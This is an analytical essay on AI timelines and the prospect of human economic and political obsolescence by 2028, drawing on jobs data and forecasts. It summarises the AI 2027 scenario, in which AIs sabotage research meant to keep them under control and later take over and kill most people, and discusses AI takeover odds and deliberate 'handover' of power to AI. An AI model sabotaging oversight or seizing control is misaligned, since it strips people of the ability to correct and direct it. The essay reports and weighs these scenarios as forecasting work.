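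In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by how much computation they take and assume that AI can do every task below a line that rises over time. If there is a hardest human task, the line eventually passes it, and from then on an hour of work earns no more than the capital that could replace it. They find that wages can change dramatically even before that. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) includes a scenario in which full automation takes up to 20 years. In another, AI quickly automates a large block of work, such as all cognitive work, but people keep an endless supply of harder tasks, including some that society chooses not to automate.

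The second scenario is closer to what could happen by 2028, because office work doesn't require robots. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds that things people find easy, such as handling objects, often take enormous amounts of computation. People could therefore keep doing physical work for a long time, though they would keep it forever only if computers could never do it or computing power stopped growing.

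Most office workers are protected for now because AI can't yet do all of their work. They can't count on scarce computing power to protect them for long. Chan and colleagues think OpenAI could already run 20 million AI researchers. If its computing power grew 3.3-fold a year, like the world's stock of AI chips, it could run more than 200 million within two years, even with no improvement in software. That is more than the whole American workforce of about 170 million people.

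### Work that people might keep

Some work could last because customers want a person to do it. Cowen expects people to care more about who wrote a song or a work of philosophy once AI can produce good ones and has made about two and a half times as many public appearances since GPT-4 came out. Cowen doesn't expect mass unemployment and thinks people will work very hard for years before they get more leisure.

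Restrepo is less confident that people will pay for a human touch. An AI therapist could know you perfectly, never get tired and be available at any hour, and another system could diagnose sick children better than any doctor. Few parents would refuse a better diagnosis just because it came from a machine. The preference for people seems strongest where audiences come to see a person perform, as in sport or live music. People still watch humans play chess even though computers play far better, but only a few players can make a living from it.

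Other work could last because the law requires a person to be involved. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, note that liability laws and industry rules already hold people responsible for what they deliver. How many jobs such a law saves depends on how much work the person has to do. A hospital needs very few doctors if the law lets one doctor approve a thousand AI-written prescriptions a day, but many more if a doctor has to examine every patient, which also makes patients wait longer.

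### What has happened to jobs so far

AI has not yet caused mass unemployment. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, but unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Employers had added 165,000 jobs in October, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026). Monthly figures vary too much for one bad month to mean much.

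The clearest change is among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers were mostly hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more of them. Employment fell mainly in occupations where AI replaces tasks instead of helping people do them.

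Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused all of this. The gap shrinks when they allow for differences in education, some of it began before generative AI, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among new graduates in the summer of 2026, even counting people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed. Both results can be right, because a graduate who can't find a programming job and goes into teaching adds to the 19% gap but not to unemployment. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) likewise suggests that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring.

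Employers have also expected AI to shrink their workforces more than it did. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) compares two rounds of a McKinsey survey. About a year ago, 32% of respondents thought AI would reduce their headcount over the following year, but only 14% of the latest respondents said that it had done so.

### Why software engineers still have jobs

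Software engineering is the best test so far of whether people would lose their work to AI, because AI is very good at it and few laws restrict its use. AI writes most new code at the leading laboratories and at Snap, whose chief executive put the figure at 65% in April 2026 while laying off about 1,000 people. Most engineers still have jobs because their work involves more than writing code.

American employment of software engineers is still growing, but Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study by Federal Reserve economists which found that AI has slowed this growth by about three percentage points a year. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) reports that American companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, less than half the 239,000 they hired at the peak in 2022. Openings at technology companies worldwide grew by 29% in 2024, 15% in 2025 and 2.5% over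 the past year. However, the fall in hiring began years before AI could write most of a company's code, so AI can't be the only cause.

Young software developers have done worst. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that American software job listings rose 15% while employment among young developers fell 20%.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust companies that blame AI for layoffs. Snap, for example, had lost money every year since it went public, and an activist investor was demanding cuts. New York State asks companies that announce mass layoffs to tick a box if AI was a reason. By late May only Nespresso had ticked it, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies may have reasons not to tick the box, but the number is still very small.

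They explain this by dividing engineers' work into three layers: deciding what to build, writing the software, and testing it and taking responsibility for it. They say AI has sped up the second layer enormously and the other two hardly at all. In a study of 100,000 developers that they cite, AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. Rachitsky's data fit this account fairly well. Openings for product managers, who help decide what to build, are at their highest in nearly four years, though hiring for those jobs hasn't grown.

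Cheaper software can also increase the demand for engineers. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that this has been happening for decades, because people buy so much more software when it gets cheaper and better. The United States had 500,000 computer programmers in 1995. By 2025, it had half as many, but it also had 2.25 million software developers, whose jobs are broader (DeLong, *Coding Agents as a Continuation of the Normal Technological Development*).

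Demand for software has to grow as much as each engineer's output to keep every engineer in work, whether output rises by 30% or tenfold. Narayanan and Kapoor think demand is far from its limit, and they compare the engineer of the future to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. But one crane operator does the work of many labourers, so people can stay in control of the machines while most workers lose their jobs.

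The "won't" in their title is too strong. They argue that better models alone can't take over deciding what to build and delivering it. But a superintelligence would by definition be better than the best engineers at making those decisions and checking that the result works. For that case, they argue instead that people can choose to stay accountable through norms, law and policy. Their forecast about jobs therefore depends on whether people keep enough political control to make that choice.

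### Losing influence without a takeover

People could lose their influence even if no AI system rebels. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because institutions depend on them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. People can therefore put pressure on institutions by striking, refusing orders or taking their money elsewhere. If AI replaces people in these roles, they lose that leverage, even if they can still vote.

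Companies might replace their staff with AI because their competitors are doing so. As wages shrink, the government would collect more of its revenue from AI companies and less from workers, so it would have more reason to please the companies. The companies could use their money to win friendlier laws, which would speed up the replacement. Meanwhile, AI would write more of what people read and keep more of them company, so it would also influence what they want. Each step could look sensible to those who take it. Restrepo concludes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed". Workers would then gain nothing by going on strike.

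But people's rights don't have to depend on their being useful. Most pensioners don't work, yet British voters have kept a generous guarantee on the state pension, which Cowen considers a terrible idea. Unlike horses, people can also own the machines. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource like land and sharing the returns. If citizens owned a large share of this computing power, their income would rise as wages became less important, and governments would still have reason to listen to them.

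But somebody has to enforce the law. Pensioners can rely on their votes because human officials, police and soldiers carry out the result of an election. If AI did those jobs, whoever controlled the AI might be able to ignore the election. Countries also compete. Kokotajlo told Douthat that if one country kept its superintelligence locked up while a rival used one throughout its economy and army, the rival would have complete technological dominance after a year or so. That is probably too fast, given how long factories take to build, but fear alone could lead a government to drop its safeguards. Law and ownership could keep people in charge, but only if people secured them while governments and companies still needed human cooperation.

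Some people in the industry don't expect humans to stay in charge. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with someone who builds AI at a large laboratory and who expected superintelligence to disempower humanity permanently. He said, "It's not my preferred outcome", but he feared human extinction more. Others welcome what they call "handover", in which people deliberately let an AI they trust direct the future. Teslo reads a recent essay by Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, as support for letting a godlike AI choose its own direction once people are satisfied that it is fully aligned (that its goals are good).

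Teslo objects that it is unclear how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, or when most of humanity would have agreed to the handover. The essay is based on three weeks in the city, so it can't show how common these views are. But a handover could happen much faster than gradual disempowerment, because it might need only a decision by the few people who controlled the system.

### What could happen by the end of 2028

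People are very unlikely to become economically obsolete within two years. AI would have to repair roofs and look after patients as well as do office work, and Binder calculates that building enough robots would take years. Many office workers could lose their jobs sooner, but probably not through slower hiring alone. If a tenth of a profession's workers leave each year and employers replace nobody, 81% of the jobs remain after two years. Employers would have to dismiss large numbers of people, and AI has so far led few of them to do that.

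People could become obsolete in the political sense sooner, because that doesn't require robots or new factories. A few governments and companies make many of the most important decisions, and they could hand those decisions to a superintelligence within months, while nearly everyone still had a job. But people would still be running the power stations and staffing the armies at the end of 2028, so they could refuse to cooperate. For people to lose all influence by then, most of them would have to accept the AI's decisions, either because it persuaded them or because they didn't notice what was happening. It is easier to imagine that governments hand over decisions by 2028 and people later find they can't take them back.

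## What forecasters expect by the end of 2028

Hardly any forecaster gives a date for human obsolescence. Most forecast what AI will be able to do, and they choose different abilities. One person may have in mind an AI that writes all of a company's code, another an AI that can do any office job, and both may call it AGI. The AI Futures Project separates four milestones:

- An Automated Coder is good enough that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
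- A superhuman AI researcher could replace all of the company's human researchers as well.
- A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it could do all white-collar work.
- A superintelligence is further ahead of the best humans than the best humans are ahead of an ordinary professional. The project's model sets the gap at twice the size.

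### The AI 2027 scenario

The scenario *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, and its co-author Eli Lifland summarizes it in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. In it, AI makes software progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026 as it would be with people alone. In early 2027, a company called OpenBrain comes close to automating all its coding, and China steals its model. Over the rest of that year, AI improves itself from full coding automation to superintelligence.

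The company's staff then notice signs that the AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control. A committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. In the ending the authors consider more likely, the company carries on. The AIs start an industrial boom in 2028, with robots that build more robots, and by 2030 they control practically everything, though people may still formally approve decisions. The AIs then kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending, the company pauses for a few months, switches to a safer design and gets lucky.

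Even in this scenario, people are not economically obsolete by the end of 2028. The AIs wait until 2030 to get rid of people, to be sure of surviving without their help.

When the team began writing *AI 2027*, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion (the date with a 50% chance on either side). By publication his median had moved to 2028, and his co-authors had later ones. They kept 2027 because he still considered it the most likely single year, and because changing it would have taken a lot of rewriting. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander suggests treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means there is about a four in five chance that events go more slowly.

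### Later dates, then earlier ones

Kokotajlo and Lifland have revised their dates several times since then. The table gives their medians.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

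In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its old forecasting model with one that put full coding automation three to five years later. The change came mainly from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. Lifland's own forecast moved less because he had never fully trusted the old model, which had put a superhuman coder in December 2028 when his own median was 2030. His new range was wide, with a 10% chance of full coding automation by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would not happen before 2085.

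AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo and Lifland had decided that METR's time horizon was doubling about every four months, not every five and a half. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. That change alone makes the date about six months earlier, since tripling the time horizon takes 1.6 doublings of about four months each.

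But nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, so Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two other methods in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding. For the second, Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made coding twice as fast, that the gain over working without AI doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make coding 20 times as fast. The gain is the speed multiple minus 1, so it has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the arrival of an Automated Coder in May 2028.

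The three methods gave similar dates, but the authors still disagreed widely. Brendan Halstead's median was January 2029, between the other two authors' medians. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance by October 2070.

### The update of November 10

Less than three months later, METR published its estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, the probability of an effect that large by November had been less than 4%.

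All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows down. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. This was a big change for Lifland, who in August had thought it about as likely as not that even the easier milestone, an Automated Coder, would take until 2030.

They used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

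| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate the speed-up that staff report in their own work | mid-2028 |
| Extrapolate the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | late 2027 |
| Extrapolate how much more each point on Epoch AI's capabilities index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Use Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming a software intelligence explosion | some time in 2027 |
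| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The first three methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their dates could be too late. But staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them, which could make the dates too early. The last method gives a later date if the runs must also match the team's estimate that AI sped up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May 2026.

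The methods draw on much of the same information about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The last method also keeps only the small fraction of the model's runs in which AI speeds up research fastest, and these are the wrong runs to keep if METR's estimate is too high. If the overall speed-up were 1.3, the low end of METR's range, and AI's share of it were unchanged, AI's own effect would be only 1.24.

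Lifland and colleagues admit that they don't yet know why their model was wrong. One possible reason is that the December 2025 revision reduced the speed-up expected before full automation, which is where the surprise came. Because the model needed such a large correction in November, it could need another next year, in either direction.

### Behind the scenario but accelerating faster

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the first months of the scenario with reality and found that the things they could measure were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data, they raised this to about 75% in July, and in August they put it at 70–90%.

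At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff that it spreads over 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in training compute and staff to slow, which would move the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The overall figure combined very different results. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, they had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Second Thoughts, a blog on AI, pointed out that by their own estimate, AI research had sped up only 17% as much as they had predicted.

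By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the same speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Both findings can be true because the 65% grade describes how far AI had come by the end of 2025, while the November figure describes how much AI was adding to the pace almost a year later. Progress can be behind the scenario overall and still be moving faster than the scenario requires. But the estimates also rely on different evidence, and part of the swing from far behind to five months ahead could be measurement error, since nobody had measured the speed-up well in 2025 and METR's figure is still very uncertain.

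### Other forecasts from autumn 2026

METR's report prompted others to publish their own forecasts. Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Christiano in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) and hosted Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Patel explained his own view in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Demis Hassabis had given his forecast shortly before METR's report, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) covers the forecast by Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis.

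| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | the same | up to 20% before 2029 |
| Christiano | AI much better than people at almost everything | about a third by November 2027 if nobody slows down |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | by 2030, possibly in 2027 |
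| Legg | "Minimal AGI", roughly the thinking that people can typically do | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Mowshowitz | superhuman AI researcher | somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

Legg's milestone is much easier to reach than Hassabis's, which may be why they seem to disagree about the date. Hassabis has proposed a test in which an AI that knows only what people knew in 1911 has to work out general relativity. Earlier in 2026, he expected AGI in three to five years.

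Christiano used to be the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he changed his mind because of METR's findings and hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic produced in about a month. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but gave his forecast as a private citizen.

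He also came closest to forecasting political obsolescence. He put the risk of an AI takeover within the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and said it would be significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. Over a longer period, he sees a 50% chance of disaster if developers proceed as fast as they can, according to Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

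Earlier in the year, Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. He changed his mind mainly because of progress in mathematics, where AI went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward, in September 2026. Toby Ord objects that AI can prove things but has shown little sign of asking deep questions. Patel answers that AI companies want to know which changes make a model better, which doesn't require deep questions, and that an AI could find many such changes by repeatedly combining known ideas. He also cites Anthropic's figure that Claude led more than 26% of its research work in August, up from under 1% in February.

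The comparison with mathematics is weaker for ideas that need experiments on scarce chips, because those experiments take more computing power than checking a proof.

Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028. He considers it possible but unlikely that humanity will lose control of its future in 2027. He also thinks many of the people who recently changed their minds should have done so months earlier, since METR mostly confirmed what the companies had been saying.

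The forecasters in this group influence each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately. Christiano, Patel and the AI Futures Project all rely on METR's report, and Patel wrote much of his essay with Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*.

### Sceptics and surveys

Erdil disagrees with Kokotajlo about the software intelligence explosion. AI could make ten years of progress in six months on a fixed stock of chips only if the feedback continued while efficiency grew by many factors of ten. Erdil sees too little evidence for that and gives such an explosion a 10–20% chance in the next three years. His median estimate for full automation is 2040. He expects that AI in 2027 will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

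Erdil's 20% is still a substantial chance of a sudden takeoff, and Patel was surprised by how much Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed. That 20% is odds of one to four, compared with one to one for Kokotajlo's 50%. Evidence four times as likely to appear if a takeoff is coming as if it isn't would raise Erdil's estimate to 50%.

Other sceptics expect less. Naam, who calculated that the self-improvement loop is far too weak to sustain itself, expects rapid progress but no jump soon. Narayanan and Kapoor forecast AI's economic effects rather than its abilities, and expect those effects to take decades. Their forecast could still be right even if Legg's minimal AGI arrives in 2027.

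In surveys, AI researchers long gave much later dates than most of these individuals. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), respondents in 2016 gave a combined 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2058, and new respondents in 2019 gave 2060. But when people from the first survey were asked again, their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076.

By the 2023 survey, the date for a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task had moved up to 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027. But the survey gave a 50% chance of machines being able to do every occupation only by 2116, and a 10% chance by 2037. A machine that outperforms people at every task should be able to do every occupation, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain except by the wording of the questions. AI Futures Project concludes that most experts haven't thought much about the subject. In December 2025 it also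 cited a combined forecast from the websites Metaculus and Manifold that gave AGI a 50% chance by 2030.

These surveys are poor evidence about 2028 because they are old and the answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded. They do show that expecting AI to do every job within two years is far from the usual view among researchers.

### Too slow about abilities, too fast about their effects

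In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with results. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting world politics, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts were more accurate but also underestimated it. Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, a panel that regularly surveys all three groups.

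| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% in September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time | 3 hours (most of the panel) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

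The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. AI solved a problem of that difficulty 28 years earlier than forecast.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which had a median of 2050 for AGI, now looks too slow. A comment under the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's explanation that Cotra was close on spending and chip prices but assumed algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when they improved by 200%. Over six years, algorithms would become about five times as efficient at 30% a year and 729 times as efficient at 200%.

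Other forecasts have predicted progress too early. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades prominent public predictions. It had settled five by September, and the only one that came true was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four failed predictions were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, that it would write 90% of code by 2025, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five predictions are a small sample, and the site picks the most prominent ones, which are probably bolder than most.

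People who follow AI closely have also sometimes expected too much. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, posted in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that there had been good arguments for expecting very fast progress that year, with models succeeding at eight-hour tasks half the time by then. Progress was only a little faster than before, with no large jump.

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI's test scores, mathematical ability and revenue would grow. But three of the Ledger's four failures concern work that AI was expected to take over, and Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment by now. This record is a reason to take early dates for a superhuman AI researcher seriously, but it doesn't give similar support to early dates for an automated economy.

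Todd found that AI company leaders' forecasts were only slightly too early. What they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. If the same factor of one to three applies to longer forecasts, Hassabis's estimate of two to three years becomes two to nine, and AGI would arrive between 2028 and 2035. Legg has been unusually consistent, having predicted in about 2000 that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s.

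### Multiplying the premises

Human obsolescence by the end of 2028 can be unlikely even if there is a high chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The following example illustrates this with made-up chances. It leaves out the premise that one system gets far ahead, because obsolescence doesn't require it.

| What has to happen in time | Chance | Chance of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI does AI research by itself | 60% | 60% |
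| The improvement feeds itself | 60% | 36% |
| Scarce inputs don't slow it much | 60% | 22% |
| AI transforms the physical economy by the end of 2028 | 5% | 1.1% |
| Production then no longer needs people | 50% | 0.5% |

Political obsolescence doesn't require the last two steps. If we assume that, after the first three, there is a 30% chance that people lose control of decisions by the end of 2028, the overall probability is 6.5%, about 12 times the economic figure. Christiano would probably replace the 30% with a higher number. He estimates a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year at full speed, and a significantly more than 10% chance of a takeover in that year. If only a superintelligence could take over, these estimates imply that more than 30% of the cases with superintelligence would lead to a takeover within the year.

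Multiplying 60% by itself in this way assumes that the first three premises are independent, but they probably aren't. An AI good enough to do all the research would also be better at finding ways around a shortage of chips. Imagine that we live in one of two equally likely worlds. In the first, AI turns out to be good at overcoming obstacles, and each of the three premises has a 90% chance. In the second it doesn't, and each has a 30% chance. Each premise still has a 60% chance on average, but the chance that all three hold is

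½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.3³ = 38%,

compared with 22% if they were independent. With the same later steps, the chance of political obsolescence rises to 11%. Economic obsolescence stays just under 1%, because the physical economy is still the main obstacle.

However, if AI visibly took over its own research, governments might become more willing to stop it, which would make the later premises less likely. The forecasts by Lifland and colleagues leave this possibility out. If there were a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent a takeoff before 2029, the 38% in the example would fall to 26%, the chance of political obsolescence to 8% and the chance of economic obsolescence to 0.7%.

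## What evidence would distinguish a sudden takeoff from gradual change

An observation helps distinguish a sudden takeoff from gradual change only if it is more likely on one view than on the other, so an impressive result that both sides expected does not favor either view.

A sign is evidence for a sudden takeoff only if it is more likely to appear when a takeoff is coming than when change will be gradual. Suppose someone gives a sudden takeoff a 20% chance, so that out of 100 possible worlds, 20 are heading for a takeoff and 80 for gradual change. If a sign appears in 60% of the takeoff worlds and 30% of the gradual ones, that makes 12 takeoff worlds and 24 gradual ones. For anyone who sees the sign, the chance of a sudden takeoff is now 12 in 36, or 33%. If the sign appeared in 60% of both kinds, it would appear in 12 takeoff worlds and 48 gradual ones, and the chance would still be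 20%.

If the sign hasn't appeared by the time it should have, the probability of a sudden takeoff falls from 20% to 12.5%, because the sign is missing from 8 takeoff worlds and 56 gradual ones (8 of 64).

Three independent signs, each twice as likely under a sudden takeoff as under gradual change, would raise the probability of a sudden takeoff from 20% to 67%. But signs are rarely independent. When a company builds one very good model, the model's benchmark scores, the company's revenue and its staff's reports of working faster all go up together. Someone who counts these as three separate pieces of evidence will become far too confident.

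### Signs to expect either way

Many of the best-known signs are weak evidence because both sides predicted them. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, is a joint statement by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Narayanan and Kapoor. All five thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would beat the best humans on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Saturated benchmarks are therefore little help in deciding between the two views, and they can't measure further progress once models get everything right.

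High scores also don't show whether an AI is reliable enough to work unchecked. In the July conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that is 70% accurate. If it always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, a company can safely give it those tasks, but if it fails at random on any task 30% of the time, somebody has to check everything. Narayanan's team found that accuracy rose sharply over about two years, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

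Embarrassing AI failures are equally poor evidence for gradual change. None of the five authors would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website.

The share of code that AI writes is weak evidence for either view. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work to begin with, so both sides can accept that AI will soon write nearly all code and still disagree about the other two thirds of the work.

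Todd likes revenue as a measure because companies can't easily game it. But high revenue alone wouldn't distinguish the two scenarios, because a sudden takeoff needs it to pay for chips and gradual change would also make AI a very large industry. Accelerating revenue growth can also mislead. Todd found that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If two companies start with 90% and 10% of the market and grow 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, even though each company's growth rate stays the same.

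Both sides predicted flat GDP before a takeoff, so it isn't evidence against one. In their joint statement, they expected the world of early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025. Flat GDP three or four years after someone had built a superintelligence would be much stronger evidence against a sudden takeoff, because the two views make different predictions for that period.

### What would change each side's mind

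The joint statement grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where some of its authors looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. They did agree on one development that would refute the gradual view. If someone develops and deploys "strong AGI" within a decade, meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top humans, then AI is not a normal technology. That would settle the argument, but too late to serve as a warning.

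An early sign of a sudden takeoff would be AI improving itself. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* says its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is whether, in the next two to ten years, AI will enter a self-improvement loop strong enough to overcome the obstacles they describe. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

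However, an announcement of self-improvement might not persuade them. In the July talk, Narayanan pointed out that "self-improvement" could mean a model that tries thousands of small changes to its own design and keeps those that work, which he called "glorified hyperparameter search", or AI that replaces the creativity of the whole worldwide research community. He also argued that self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy and superintelligence don't imply one another. So the two sides need to agree on what kind of self-improvement would count.

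Finding a test has become easier since the workshop, because one side now expects faster progress. In November 2025 all five authors thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later, the AI Futures Project put the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. If we use the middle of that range, 50%, and assume the gradual view allows 1%, someone who gives the AI Futures Project a 20% chance of being right should raise that to 93% if such an AI exists by the end of 2027, and lower it to 11% if it doesn't. A miss would lower confidence in the forecast much less than a hit would raise it, because the forecasters themselves thought a miss was about as likely as a hit.

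More data may not settle the argument. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on the same workshop, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology hosted. It found that each side could explain away evidence against its view. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, for example, one side saw a lack of general intelligence and the other saw poor software tools that would soon improve. When AI took over more research tasks, one side expected the rest to follow, and the other thought that AI was taking the easy tasks and would soon stall.

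They also describe a possibility in which both sides are partly right. AI automates one research task after another and progress becomes very fast, but people keep discovering new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. To recognise this case, someone would have to record each year both how researchers spend their time and which of their old tasks AI can do.

### Research that nobody has specified in advance

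Toner and colleagues arrange the work of AI research on a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, followed by running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting strategy. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. They warned that evidence of progress there might not appear until shortly before AI could do all of AI research.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried a new kind of test. They chose two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so an AI agent couldn't look up the findings. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 each paper's research question, six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use, chips for experiments and internet access. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's versions.

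The agent did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers scored its two papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. It dropped its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and left more than half of its AI budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agent added caveats instead of changing the research. A second system, running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated one of the projects and failed in nearly all the same ways. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tested seven models on 36 long research tasks, similarly describes today's agents as "more like engineering optimizers than fully autonomous researchers".

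Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who worked on the study, expect gradual change, but the low scores make it unlikely that bias explains the rejections. Even so, the result hardly favours either side, because the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, not in the summer of 2026. Developers have also released stronger models since then. Repeating the test at the end of 2027 would be far more informative, and another failure then would be hard to reconcile with that forecast.

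### Eight signs

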